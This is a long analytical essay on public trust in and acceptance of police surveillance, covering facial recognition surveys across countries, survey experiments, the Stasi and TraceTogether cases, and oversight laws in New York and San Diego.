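Trust and acceptance appear to rise together across countries only when China is included, and China is where answers about trust are hardest to believe. Germans were more than twice as likely as Britons to trust their government "a lot" (23% against 10%), but they were no more likely to accept the cameras.

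Trust alone also doesn't easily explain which operators people accept. In the UK, 47% would accept facial recognition managed by central government and 20% would accept it from a private company, but 51% would accept it from a partnership between the two. Partnerships also had more support than either operator alone in the US and in Germany, where 58% would accept a partnership, 37% central government and 15% a company. If people judged only the operator, support for a partnership should fall between support for its two members. Perhaps people expect each partner to hold the other accountable, or perhaps "partnership" just sounds reassuring. Kostka and colleagues suspect that the public has a limited understanding of these arrangements, since nearly all state surveillance already involves a private supplier.

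Perceived threats to privacy had the strongest association with attitudes. Steinacker and colleagues used an ordered logit regression, which estimates how each answer shifts the odds that a person chooses a more accepting response when the other answers stay the same. Seeing the technology as a threat to privacy had a coefficient of −2.56. To turn this into odds, one calculates

*e*^(−2.56) ≈ 0.08

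so the odds fall to about a thirteenth. If a woman who sees no threat has an even chance of accepting the technology, the model gives an otherwise similar woman who does see one a chance of about 7%. Believing that facial recognition increases security roughly doubled the odds. Worry about terrorism went with greater acceptance in the three democracies, but worry about crime made no detectable difference in any of the four countries. The privacy result probably exaggerates the effect of privacy concern, because people who already oppose a technology will readily call it a threat.

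More surprisingly, people in Germany and the UK who thought that facial recognition increases surveillance were *more* likely to accept it, so being unaware of the surveillance cannot explain their acceptance. In China, people who thought this were less likely to accept it.

Trust still matters. *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023), a later paper on the same four countries, found that people who trust government institutions are generally more willing to accept facial recognition in public, although privacy concerns matter more. Trust can predict which Germans accept the cameras without explaining why Germans accept them less than Britons do. Trusting Germans may be more accepting than distrustful Germans, even if Germans at every level of trust are warier than equally trusting Britons.

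Historical memory is a popular explanation for German wariness, and the 2023 paper found that awareness of past surveillance shapes opinion. But the 2019 survey gives no sign that direct experience of a surveillance state lowers acceptance. Acceptance was 40% in the former East Germany, where the state had spied on its citizens within living memory, and 37% in the West. The eastern sample, with only 172 people, was too small to distinguish the two figures.

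### Reading a Chinese answer about trust

Respondents in China may fear that the government will learn of their criticism. Kostka and colleagues told participants that their data was anonymous, but they accept that cautious people may still have given false answers, which researchers call *preference falsification*. In China, 85% of respondents said they trusted their government, 30 percentage points more than in Germany. For actual trust in China to be as low as the German figure, about a third of those who claimed to trust their government would have to have answered falsely, which is a large share but not an impossible one.

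Falsified answers can also make trust and acceptance look related when they are not. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 300 are afraid and give the approved answer to every question. Among the other 700, half trust the government and half accept facial recognition, and the two attitudes are unrelated. In the results, 650 people say they trust the government, and 475 of them (73%) say they accept the technology. Only 50% of the 350 who say they do not trust the government accept it, and this 23-point gap comes entirely from the answers of the 300 who are afraid.

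Researchers can get round this problem with a *list experiment*. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% of people trust the government. Comparing that share with the answers to a direct question would show how much of the stated trust was self-censorship. The four-country survey asked about trust directly, so its figure of 85% is not corrected for self-censorship.

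Half of the Chinese respondents said they did not know whether their government had ever used surveillance against its own citizens in a negative way, a larger share than in any of the other countries. They may have been cautious or, where the state controls the news, may not have known. Kostka (2023), in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, classed up to 10% of Chinese citizens as doubters of digital technologies such as facial recognition and the social credit system. This figure is better read as the share willing to voice doubts than as the share who have them.

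Chinese respondents speak more freely about companies. Ritchie and colleagues cite a Beijing News survey in which more than 80% opposed facial recognition in the city's commercial zones. In the four-country survey, only 17% of Chinese respondents would accept a private company as the operator, compared with 60% for central government. This pattern could equally mean that people trust the state more than business or that they have learned it is safer to criticise business.

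Some of the trust may well be sincere. Ritchie and colleagues held focus groups in China, Australia and the UK, and participants in each country seemed confident that their own government would use the technology responsibly but worried about other governments. An Australian participant described China as an emerging police state. A Chinese participant thought China "may be okay" but feared the technology would deepen judicial bias in the United States.

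### Support with conditions

In Britain, most people attach conditions to their support. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in 2019 that the public gave police facial recognition no unconditional support, and 55% of its respondents wanted the government to limit police use. In the ICO's 2025 survey, 81% agreed that officers should check matches manually, and 91% wanted all UK forces to follow the same rules.

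A person who accepts the cameras only if someone checks the results relies on the checker and does not need to trust the police. Accountability is supposed to replace trust in this way, but it can do so only if the checks exist, and many people seem unsure what the present rules are. Only 42% of the ICO's respondents thought that all forces already followed the same rules, yet 48% considered current regulation appropriate and another 38% were neutral. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a June 2025 survey of more than 2,000 adults conducted with Liberty, found significant gaps in public awareness of how little regulation there is. Some conditional supporters may therefore believe that their conditions have already been met, in which case they are trusting the British state in general rather than the police.

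Some facts could undermine that belief. Liberty points out that police watchlists had included hundreds of children, some as young as 12, and that forces had lobbied to use systems they knew were racially biased. It wants the government to halt the rollout until safeguards are in place, and says the public wants safeguards too. The ICO's figures support the claim that the public wants safeguards much better than they support a halt, since 63% were comfortable with police use under the rules at the time.

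Human review may also protect people less than they expect. Ritchie and Gray report that error rates reached 32.5% and 34% in two standard tests that ask people whether two photographs show the same person. Ritchie and colleagues also cite experiments in which knowing an earlier decision, by software or another person, biased people's judgement of a match. Review still makes a named person answerable for the decision to stop someone, a benefit that error rates don't measure.

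Findings differ on how much transparency the public wants, probably because the questions were different. The ICO made survey respondents choose between safety and openness, and 61% put effectiveness first, accepting that the public might not always know when the police were using facial recognition if this improved safety. Participants could ask for both when the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, held three focus groups with 36 Londoners in June 2026, and even some who did not mind surveillance wanted signs wherever live cameras were operating. Both findings are also compatible with a system in which the police hide some deployments from the public but disclose all of them to an inspector.

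### Cameras as a remedy for bad policing

The same discussions, reported in the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology*, suggest that distrust can increase support for surveillance. Participants described the Metropolitan Police as stretched, slow and unreliable. One saw no point in reporting a stolen phone "because nothing's going to get done". Yet most wanted the police to use more technology, and several said officers should have the best available. People who think the police fail because they have too few officers may see a machine that searches crowds as a way to help them.

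Doubting that the police are competent is a reason to want better tools for them, but doubting that they are fair is a reason to keep powerful tools out of their hands. A minority in the groups doubted the police's fairness, and one participant called the force "still institutionally racist". The Police Foundation thought that technology was unlikely to improve trust among such people without better vetting and credible independent scrutiny. A survey that measures only whether people trust the police puts both kinds of doubter in the same category, which may be one reason why so many "distrustful" respondents support the cameras.

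Familiarity also mattered. Participants accepted CCTV and licence plate readers with little argument because they saw them as an established part of life, but they debated live facial recognition at length. The group most relaxed about it did not fully understand that the system compares faces only with a watchlist, or that the police discard scans that match nobody on it, so knowledge of these safeguards cannot have put them at ease. The Police Foundation could not tell whether this group would support searches of larger image collections, such as driving licence photographs.

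One person can hold several of these views at once, wanting more cameras while worrying about hackers and future governments. As one participant said, "It just takes… a government to change." With only thirty-six participants, we can't tell how common any of these views is.

### Acceptance or resignation

Some people who say they accept surveillance may have given up resisting it. The most direct evidence comes from interviews in China and Germany for the 2023 four-country study. According to *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, Chinese interviewees expressed helplessness or resignation and expected both businesses and the government to harvest their data. One said personal information had leaked long before facial recognition arrived. A German who did not fear the technology said, "The German government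 knows everything about me anyway."

Participants in British focus groups made similar remarks. One Londoner told the ICO's researchers, "We have CCTV footage of us almost 24/7 now", and many participants thought retrospective face searches "felt no different" from what the police already did with recordings. In the ICO's survey, 63% believed the police were already using facial recognition to monitor crowds at protests, and only 6% thought the police used it in none of the six situations the survey asked about. These beliefs were no more common in London and South Wales, where police have used live cameras, than elsewhere. People seem to have picked up a general impression that surveillance is everywhere, and those who have may see little point in objecting to one more system.

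Participants in the Police Foundation's groups also talked about police AI as inevitable. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation* (2025), an online survey of 10,114 people across the UK, found that 61.3% supported the police using AI. This figure does not distinguish people who want the technology from people who assume they will get it anyway.

Surveys reveal more when they ask what people would choose if they had an alternative. Kostka and colleagues cite a Chinese study of 6,100 people in which 75% would have liked the option of traditional identification instead of facial recognition, and 83% wanted more control over their data. In their own survey, 67% of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition. The samples differ, but if the 75% and 67% figures are both roughly right, at least two in five Chinese people accept the technology but would still like a way to avoid it.

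Resignation seems a weaker explanation for acceptance in Britain. In the ICO's survey, 78% agreed that facial recognition is a helpful and necessary tool for public safety, and 62% agreed that society benefits from police use. Only 9% disagreed that society benefits, so at most 9% can have been comfortable with the technology while denying its benefits. There could be a larger resigned group among the 28% who were neutral, because someone who has stopped thinking of surveillance as a choice has little reason to form a view of its benefits.

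## Whether trust is a cause or a consequence

Police chiefs cannot use surveys that record attitudes only once to decide whether to earn trust before buying cameras or to buy the cameras and expect trust to follow. To find out, researchers have to change either trust or the use of cameras and measure the effect on the other, or study an event that changed one of them.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, and only 12.4%, about 31 studies, used *survey experiments*, which randomly assign each respondent a description to read. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and past dealings with the police, so the description explains any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance.

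### A stop and search, with and without an algorithm

In *Artificial fairness?* (2021), Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues report a November 2020 study in which 642 UK residents read a short story about a police decision. In one story, a sergeant searches some men who are behaving suspiciously. In the other, an inspector sends extra officers to a crime hotspot, which leaves fewer elsewhere. The officer relies either on experience or on an algorithm. The decision either achieves nothing or succeeds, meaning that the sergeant finds items that could be used in a crime or that crime at the hotspot falls by 16%.

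Participants then rated the decision and said how much they supported police use of algorithms in general. The table shows scores averaged across the two stories, with zero as the mean for all participants.

| What participants read | Trust in the decision | Support for police algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's experience, success | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Officer's experience, failure | −0.09 | −0.07 |
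| Algorithm, success | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Algorithm, failure | −0.38 | −0.03 |

People trusted decisions based on experience more than those based on an algorithm, by 0.31 points. This is a modest difference. Take one person at random from each group, and the one who read about an officer's experience would be the more trusting about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference at all. The whole gap came from the hotspot story. In the stop and search, people trusted the algorithm just as much, perhaps because many Britons know about racial disparities in such searches and are readier to let a machine decide. (The paper's abstract also reports that people thought the algorithm's decisions less fair, but its results show no overall difference in fairness.)

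Reading about an algorithm raised support for police algorithms slightly, by 0.19 points. Among those who read about one, support was another 0.25 points higher when the decision was successful. Hobson and colleagues attribute this second effect to trust and perceived fairness. Success made people view the decision more favorably, and those who did supported algorithms more. Once the statistical model accounted for these views, success had no direct effect on support. They conclude that people use trust as a shortcut when judging technology they know little about.

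The top half of the table gives a reason to doubt this. When an officer's own judgement succeeded, trust in the decision rose by about as much as when an algorithm succeeded, but support for algorithms did not rise at all. If people extended their trust in the police to new tools, that support should have risen too. Perhaps people who see a tool work just think better of that tool. The contrast between the two halves narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), so this evidence is only suggestive.

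The experiment also measured trust only loosely. Participants gave their ratings after learning the outcome of the decision, whereas trust matters most when people cannot find out. They were all recruited through a website that pays people to take part, and two-thirds were women and more than half were under 35. They answered a few months after a British government algorithm had downgraded almost 40% of school-leavers' exam results, which probably lowered their ratings of the algorithm in the experiment.

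### The sheriff and the FBI

A cleaner test would vary people's trust in the operator while keeping the technology the same. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues came close to this in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, a survey of 4,198 Americans in the winter of 2021–22. Respondents read that either their local sheriff's office or the FBI was considering an AI tool, either to predict where crime was likely or to look for misconduct by officers. Every version included a warning that such tools may make errors and violate privacy.

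On a five-point scale, people trusted the sheriff's office to use the tool responsibly by 0.27 points more than they trusted the FBI. Their support for the plan rose by only 0.07, which could be chance. If the name of the agency affects support only by changing trust, dividing one effect by the other gives the effect of trust on support:

0.073 ÷ 0.267 ≈ 0.27

So an extra point of trust would add about a quarter of a point of support. Allowing for sampling error in the support figure, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to a little over half a point. The assumption behind the division is also shaky, because someone might trust the sheriff more and still think the FBI has more use for the tool. The calculation would then understate the effect of trust. But the extra trust did go with less opposition to contributing personally. About 42% of those who read about the FBI strongly opposed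 paying taxes and giving personal data for the tool, compared with 35% of those who read about the sheriff.

Half of the respondents also read a sentence saying that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. This made no detectable difference to trust or support. If people trusted agencies because they had evidence of competence, it should have made a difference. One sentence may be too little to change an opinion formed over years, and some readers may have given the agency credit for candour. Still, the result is consistent with Björklund's view that trust in institutions comes more from upbringing and habit than from how institutions perform.

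Warmth towards the police also predicted support for policing technology poorly. Democrats rated the police about 16 points lower than Republicans did on a 100-point scale, yet strong Democrats supported AI that predicts crime more than strong Republicans did (2.99 against 2.70 out of 5). On average, people did not prefer the tool that monitored officers to the one that monitored the public.

There is also evidence that the technology can affect trust. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Merola and others in which people who began with high trust in the police expressed significantly less trust after reading about licence plate readers. A police chief who relies on public trust to introduce cameras may therefore have less of it afterwards, even if nothing goes wrong.

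### Whether promised safeguards move support

People who think accountability comes before trust need an experiment that keeps the agency the same and varies the checks on it. Pew Research Center (2013) ran one by telephone in July 2013, a month after Edward Snowden's first disclosures. Interviewers asked 2,002 American adults about a government data collection programme and randomly varied how they described it. Some people heard that the programme had court approval and others heard nothing about courts. The descriptions also varied in whether the programme monitored calls or emails, whether it collected their content, and whether it was meant to fight terrorism.

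Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports that mentioning either court approval or terrorism increased support for surveillance. If half of the sample heard each version, the poll could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more, so the effect of court approval was probably at least that large. A respondent who changes her answer on hearing about a court is relying on the judge without having come to trust the spies, which is possible according to the accountability position.

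But the respondents reacted to the words "court approval" and had no way of judging the court. A secret court had approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records that Snowden had just exposed, so the phrase could reassure people about the kind of programme that had caused the scandal. A promised safeguard may raise support whether or not it is effective.

More recent American evidence on safeguards is about licence plate readers, and most of it is people's predictions of their own reactions. The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* surveyed 1,435 US adults, of whom 54.4% opposed police use in their community, 34.6% supported it and 11% were undecided. Respondents chose the safeguards they wanted, and 41.8% said independent external audits would most raise their confidence. 57.5% said their support would increase if the police adopted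 the safeguards they had chosen.

Even if every supporter and every undecided person was among that 57.5%, some opponents must have been too:

57.5 − 34.6 − 11.0 = 11.9%

So at least 12% of all respondents opposed the cameras but thought safeguards would reduce their opposition. It is unknown how many would become supporters, since a strong opponent might only become a mild one. The National Policing Institute contrasts the 57.5% with the effect of accurate but one-sided messages, which moved policy preferences by only 3.0 points in one direction and 4.4 in the other. It concludes that governance changes minds while messaging does not. But this compares a change people predicted with a change researchers measured. Many people would presumably have said yes if the institute had asked whether good information would affect their views.

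Opinions about plate readers also depend on what people think the alternative is. According to Police1's *Survey*, a news report on the same findings from September 2026, nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes even though most opposed police use of the cameras.

Rules about data seem to matter in Europe too. In *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands*, Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues (2025) showed 1,423 Dutch citizens scenarios that varied in six ways. Acceptance depended most on the threat, who was under surveillance and how long the service would keep the data. A limit on retention is a kind of safeguard, but none of the six factors was oversight by an inspector or a judge. Respondents who trusted institutions were more accepting, but this finding is a correlation because only the scenarios were randomly assigned.

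A factorial survey planned for Germany in January 2025 would separate the elements better. Bruno Albert's *Public Opinion on Government Surveillance of Smartphones* proposed showing 1,000 people surveillance policies with and without a mandatory court order, while also varying the purpose, the data and the use of AI.

German attitudes to facial recognition suggest that people may not pay attention to such details. *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024) describes a survey in which demand for regulation did not depend on whether the police identified people in real time or afterwards. People who expected discrimination wanted stricter rules, while those who trusted law enforcement were less likely to want a ban.

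A warning of abuse can have a much larger effect than any of these promises. In *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) described to respondents a digital platform that would make Russian bureaucracy more efficient and use sources such as CCTV to punish people who "violate law and order". In telephone interviews, 70.1% of the Russians who heard only this description approved. Among those also told that the state could use the platform to punish people for joining an unauthorised protest, approval was 45.9%. With this warning, approval also fell significantly in Estonia, Germany and Turkey, but not in the United States, where only 45.9% approved without it.

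The 24-point drop in Russia shows that beliefs about what a state will do with a system affect whether people accept it. This comes close to showing that trust affects acceptance, but a Russian might have known all along what her government was like and disliked the platform only after learning that it could be used against protesters.

### Snowden and TraceTogether

Real disclosures avoid the artificiality of vignettes, because people learn something about their own government and have to live with it. But it is hard to find out what they would have thought without the disclosure.

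Newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents in June 2013. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) looked for an effect on traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found that views fell abruptly that month. His method, an *interrupted time series*, projects the earlier trend forward and attributes a sudden break from it to the event. This gives persuasive evidence about timing but cannot exclude other causes. For instance, the Boston Marathon bombing in April had drawn attention to terrorism, so some of the later fall may have been interest returning to normal.

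The behavior of Penney's readers is also evidence of caution, which is different from distrust. Someone can avoid an article on explosives because he thinks a competent, honest agency might misunderstand him. Measuring trust would require asking the same question before and after June 2013, ideally in a poll already under way when the story broke, because people interviewed the day before and the day after would differ in little except what they had heard. Pew's July experiment has no such baseline, so it shows how Americans responded to the mention of a court after the disclosures, but not how the disclosures affected them.

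Singapore's case is closer to police use of a face database, because the government collected the data for a purpose that most people welcomed. TraceTogether, launched in March 2020, used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, so that officials could warn people exposed to Covid-19. Ministers assured the public that it was only for contact tracing. By the end of the year, well over half of residents had the app or a token that did the same job. On 4 January 2021, a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the ordinary criminal procedure code. The police had already done so in a murder case.

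The police had held this power all along, and the assurance did not legally restrict it. After public criticism, Parliament passed a law in February that limited police access to cases involving seven categories of serious crime. Singaporeans had supplied the data on trust, and they got an enforceable limit only after the government admitted that the assurance was wrong.

The episode is weak evidence about cause and effect. The disclosure was sudden, and neither the app nor the disease changed that week, so a fall in trust in early January would have been easy to attribute to it. But continued use is a poor measure of trust, because from May 2021 even people who felt betrayed needed the app or token to enter many public places. Because of the new law, any poll taken after February would measure the combined effect of the broken promise and the repair, and we cannot observe how trust would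 have changed if the minister had said nothing.

### Informers in East Germany

The strongest evidence that surveillance itself lowers trust concerns informers rather than cameras. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited people to report on their neighbours, colleagues and friends. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) asked whether places that had had more informers were still less trusting after German reunification in 1990.

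A simple comparison of counties would mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the state. The economists therefore compared counties on either side of the borders between Stasi districts. Each district office had some freedom in how it worked, and some recruited more heavily than others. Two neighbouring counties could have similar people and industries but different numbers of informers, for reasons that had more to do with the district office than with the residents.

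In a hypothetical example, two neighbouring counties lie on opposite sides of a district border. The first had five informers for every 1,000 residents and the second had four. Years later, 40% of people in the first county and 42% in the second say they trust others. If the border made no other difference, the extra informer per 1,000 residents lowered trust by two percentage points. The study averaged many such comparisons and found that denser surveillance led to lasting losses of trust in other people and in institutions, as well as lower incomes and more unemployment.

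The estimate isolates the effect of informers only if the districts did not differ in other ways that affect trust. A district that recruited more informers may also have had harsher party officials or punished dissidents more severely, in which case the estimate would include the effects of repression. Trusting people may also have been more likely to move away. From 1992, people could read their Stasi files and learn who had informed on them, so part of the damage may have come from the discovery.

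The result supports Björklund's suspicion that surveillance wears away the trust that permits it, but it applies poorly to facial recognition. An informer can use a friendship to gather information, which a camera on a lamp post can't do. The finding is more relevant to systems in which residents are asked to watch each other, or to a neighbourhood where the police use the cameras to decide whom to question about whom. It also shows that the harm can outlast the institution. The Stasi was dissolved in 1990, and no reform of it could have restored that trust.

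There is also no sign that lower trust led to lower acceptance, since the small eastern sample in the four-country survey accepted facial recognition about as often as the western one.

### When trust follows the election

Trust can also rise or fall without any change in surveillance. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked Americans how much they trusted information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49%. Among Democrats, it fell from 72% to 41%.

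The 2026 poll had 1,036 respondents and a margin of error of 4.1 points. If each party's supporters made up about a third of the sample, the margin would be around seven points for each group and about ten points for a change between two such polls, and both swings are far larger than that.

A rough calculation separates what the two parties had in common from what divided them. Let *c* be the change that both would have felt whoever won, for example because agencies had become more or less reliable. Let *p* be the trust that people gain when their own party takes over and lose when the other one does. Then

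*c* + *p* = 23 for Republicans

*c* − *p* = −31 for Democrats

which gives *c* = −4 and *p* = 27. On these assumptions the change of government mattered almost seven times as much as everything the parties experienced alike. The shared loss may still be real. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) shows strong trust in federal information falling on every topic it lists, including a drop from 25% to 15% for information on jobs.

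The question was about information, but party seems to shape views of surveillance too. YouGov (2025) found that 74% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats approved of how Trump was handling surveillance. In the experiment by Schiff and colleagues, Republicans trusted the sheriff's use of AI more than the FBI's by 0.64 points, whereas strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, and Biden was president at the time. In Germany, Jäger's *Security vs. civil liberties* argues that people's willingness to accept restrictions on liberty depends partly on whether they share the ideology of the politicians proposing them.

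Large partisan swings in trust could mean that people are loyal to their party and pay no attention to safeguards, or that they have noticed how weak the safeguards are. The AP-NORC figures fit both explanations. A change of government gives people evidence about their own risk, because new leaders choose new targets. A Democrat who expects to be one of them has grounds for trusting the same database less than she did before. She would have less reason to care who was in charge if courts and inspectors reliably prevented abuse.

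Either way, these swings make it hard to use public trust as a condition for surveillance. A rule requiring majority trust among both parties' supporters would not have been met in 2024, because trust fell short of a majority among Republicans, or in 2026, because it fell short in both parties. A rule based only on the national average would hide which half of the country was under surveillance by an operator it distrusted. A government that bought cameras while its own voters were trusting would, if it lost the next election, hand them to people those voters distrusted. Local police forces may be less affected, since their leadership need not change with the presidency. A national face database has no such protection, so its inspector would need a term of office and a budget that the winning party could not cut.

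## What oversight has achieved in American cities

Several American cities have passed laws to control police surveillance without waiting for residents to trust the police, so their record is a test of the accountability position. These laws are of two main kinds. A *disclosure* law makes the police publish what surveillance tools they have and the rules for using them, but the police still decide whether to use each tool. An *approval* law makes the police get permission for each tool from elected councillors, who can later withdraw it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has promoted approval laws since 2016. New York passed a disclosure law, and San Diego passed an approval law.

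### New York's disclosure law

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) acquired its surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require, according to Aronczyk (2026), in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system*. It paid for many of them through a secret spending programme. Biometric Update's *Appeals court orders NYPD facial recognition contracts made public* reports that the programme ended after the city passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, or POST Act, in 2020, and that a court has ordered the police to disclose about $3 billion worth of contracts. (The Act has nothing to do with the British parliamentary office of the same initials.)

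The POST Act requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. Each policy must cover ten subjects, including what the technology can do, who may use it, whether they need a court's permission, how long the police keep the data and which outside agencies can see it. An inspector general in the city's Department of Investigation audits compliance every year. The Act does not give anyone outside the police the power to veto a tool.

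The inspector general published the first audit in November 2022. It found that the facial recognition policy "largely complies" with the Act but gives "minimal information" about how the police use the technology, and that outsiders could not audit the searches, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. The NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022) adds that the police had grouped several tools under single policies, which impeded oversight. The full audit, the department's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022), acknowledges that the Act "imposes limited requirements", so a police force could comply with a document that told the public very little.

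The inspector general made 15 recommendations, and the Daily Dot reported that the police rejected 14 of them. The police refused to report on whether surveillance affected protected groups unequally, to name the agencies with which they shared data, or to adopt two proposals on using and auditing facial recognition. They were still considering the remaining recommendation, to issue a press release whenever they published a policy for a new technology. The inspector general could advise the police but not impose consequences.

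The police have since become more cooperative, at least formally. The inspector general's office (OIG-NYPD) reported in April 2025 that the police had accepted 21 of its 24 recommendations from the previous year. By April 2026, the office had made 275 recommendations on all subjects since its creation. The police had fully implemented 159 (58%) and rejected 47 (17%).

However, the NYPD has not fully carried out some of the recommendations it accepted. In October 2025 the OIG-NYPD checked eight accepted recommendations about the department's gang database. It found that the department still needed to explain what evidence justified adding someone and to name the outside bodies that could receive the information. According to amNY, a December 2024 audit similarly found that the department had increased its drone flights without following its own chain of command.

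### The searches that no supervisor checked

The inspector general's report on facial recognition came out on 17 November 2026. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says the inspector general again found that the police largely complied with the POST Act but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

The most serious gap concerned human review. NYPD rules require a colleague to look at each possible match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells facial recognition software, relays the finding that about a third of the searches by the police's Intelligence Division had no supervisor's review. The police ran roughly 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, but it is unclear how many went unreviewed because CaraComp's accounts differ on which unit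 ran them. *Biometrics* names the Facial Identification Section, which normally runs face searches, while *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) names the Intelligence Division. If the Facial Identification Section ran them, the one-third applies to a different set of searches, whose total is unknown.

The police could largely comply with the POST Act while skipping a third of one division's reviews because the Act mainly requires them to publish their rules. An officer who ignores a published rule breaks the department's policy but does not necessarily put the department in breach of the Act. Compliance with a disclosure law is therefore poor evidence that anyone is restraining the police.

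The inspector general also found that officers had run searches with photos of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, which is against department policy. An officer might do this when the real image is too blurred to search. The software then looks for people who resemble the celebrity, and because the celebrity only resembles the suspect, a strong match can look little like the person on camera.

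Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University's law school, had already exposed this practice in 2019, when she found that the NYPD had submitted a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson in place of a grainy image of a suspect. FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech* reports that she got the records only after more than two years of litigation. The practice continued despite her findings and six years of the POST Act.

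The Act has not limited the number of searches either. The police ran about 22,000 between October 2016 and October 2019, according to figures that S.T.O.P. (2020), a New York campaign group, obtained through a lawsuit. That is around 7,300 a year, so the 2025 total is about three and a half times as high, if both figures count the same thing. The council did not pass the Act to reduce searches, and the additional searches may have helped solve more crimes. But because the Act only requires disclosure, it gives the council no way to decide whether the growth is worthwhile.

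The report made 17 recommendations. By early December the police were still reviewing them.

### The arrest of Trevis Williams

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, 36, over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. The man they wanted was about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. Police held him for two days. His lawyer told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence showed them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

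The NYPD has a rule that should prevent such arrests. Its facial recognition policy, revised in February 2026 after the council amended the POST Act, treats a match as a lead that does not by itself justify an arrest. A spokesperson told the Amsterdam News (2025) that officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" the technology. In Williams's case, police had more than the match, because a witness picked his photo from a set they showed her.

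But the witness's choice was weaker evidence than it appeared. Software had selected Williams because his face resembled the suspect's, and a witness can make the same mistake for the same reason. If police put a lookalike's photo among five others that fit only a general description, a witness who chooses whoever looks most like the man she remembers will pick the lookalike far more often than one time in six, even if he is innocent. Williams's height was independent of his face, and checking it would have given the police a strong reason to doubt that he was the right man.

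The Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers defended Williams, complained to the inspector general that the Facial Identification Section had found no match for the suspect, and that another police unit then produced the match that led to Williams's arrest. Face searches normally cover only arrest and parole photos, and officers need special approval to search other photos. The Legal Aid Society said that in another case the fire department ran a suspect's picture through its own system, found a match and obtained driver records for the police. A court recognised that the police were relying on firefighters to do "what the NYPD could not". San Francisco's police had also turned to other agencies to get round a ban.

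Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. This is a minimum and a poor guide to the error rate, since it excludes defendants with other lawyers, and some defendants may never learn that the police used it to identify them.

In Detroit, by contrast, police agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup, which addresses the weakness in the New York case. They accepted this rule in a 2024 legal settlement after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* connects a fall in the number of searches to the stricter rules. Detroit also has an agreement with the Michigan State Police for face searches, so the fall is only reassuring if the figures include searches the state runs for the city. The fall suggests that enforceable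 limits can change how much police use a tool, but it does not prove that the remaining searches are more accurate.

### San Diego's yearly vote

San Diego's council passed its surveillance law, the TRUST Ordinance, in 2022. The police must explain what each technology does and how they will use it, a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board reviews the proposal, and the council decides whether to authorise it. The council reviews its authorisations every year. It does not have to follow the board's advice, and in 2023 it approved licence plate readers that the board had recommended rejecting. Flock Safety supplied the readers, and its customers can let other police agencies search the data their cameras collect.

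The council approved the cameras again in 2025, but support for them fell during 2026. One member, Stephen Whitburn, withdrew his support in October, and a committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the contract, as McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*. The full council was due to consider the proposal in December, but its president moved the vote to an earlier date after news broke that someone in the police department had used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim.

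Accounts of that incident differ. The summary of NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) says an officer may have misused the cameras to track the victim. The report itself says internal affairs investigators used the cameras to track both an officer and the victim because they were investigating an allegedly inappropriate relationship between the two. The department said it had used plate readers in six internal investigations and that its authorised uses included investigating allegations of misconduct.

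In that second version, the police were using surveillance to hold one of their own officers accountable. That aim is legitimate, but they also tracked a member of the public who had a particular reason to fear being followed. The case shows how broadly a police department can interpret a permitted purpose. Residents who expected licence plate readers to find stolen cars had probably not imagined this use.

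Two more council members, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, changed sides after the news. This gave opponents of the contract enough votes to override a veto, and the mayor announced that he would not issue one. On 16 November 2026, after several hours of almost entirely hostile public comment, the council voted unanimously to end its authorisation. It also voted 5–2 to stop the police from using camera-equipped streetlights, but let them keep dozens of other surveillance technologies.

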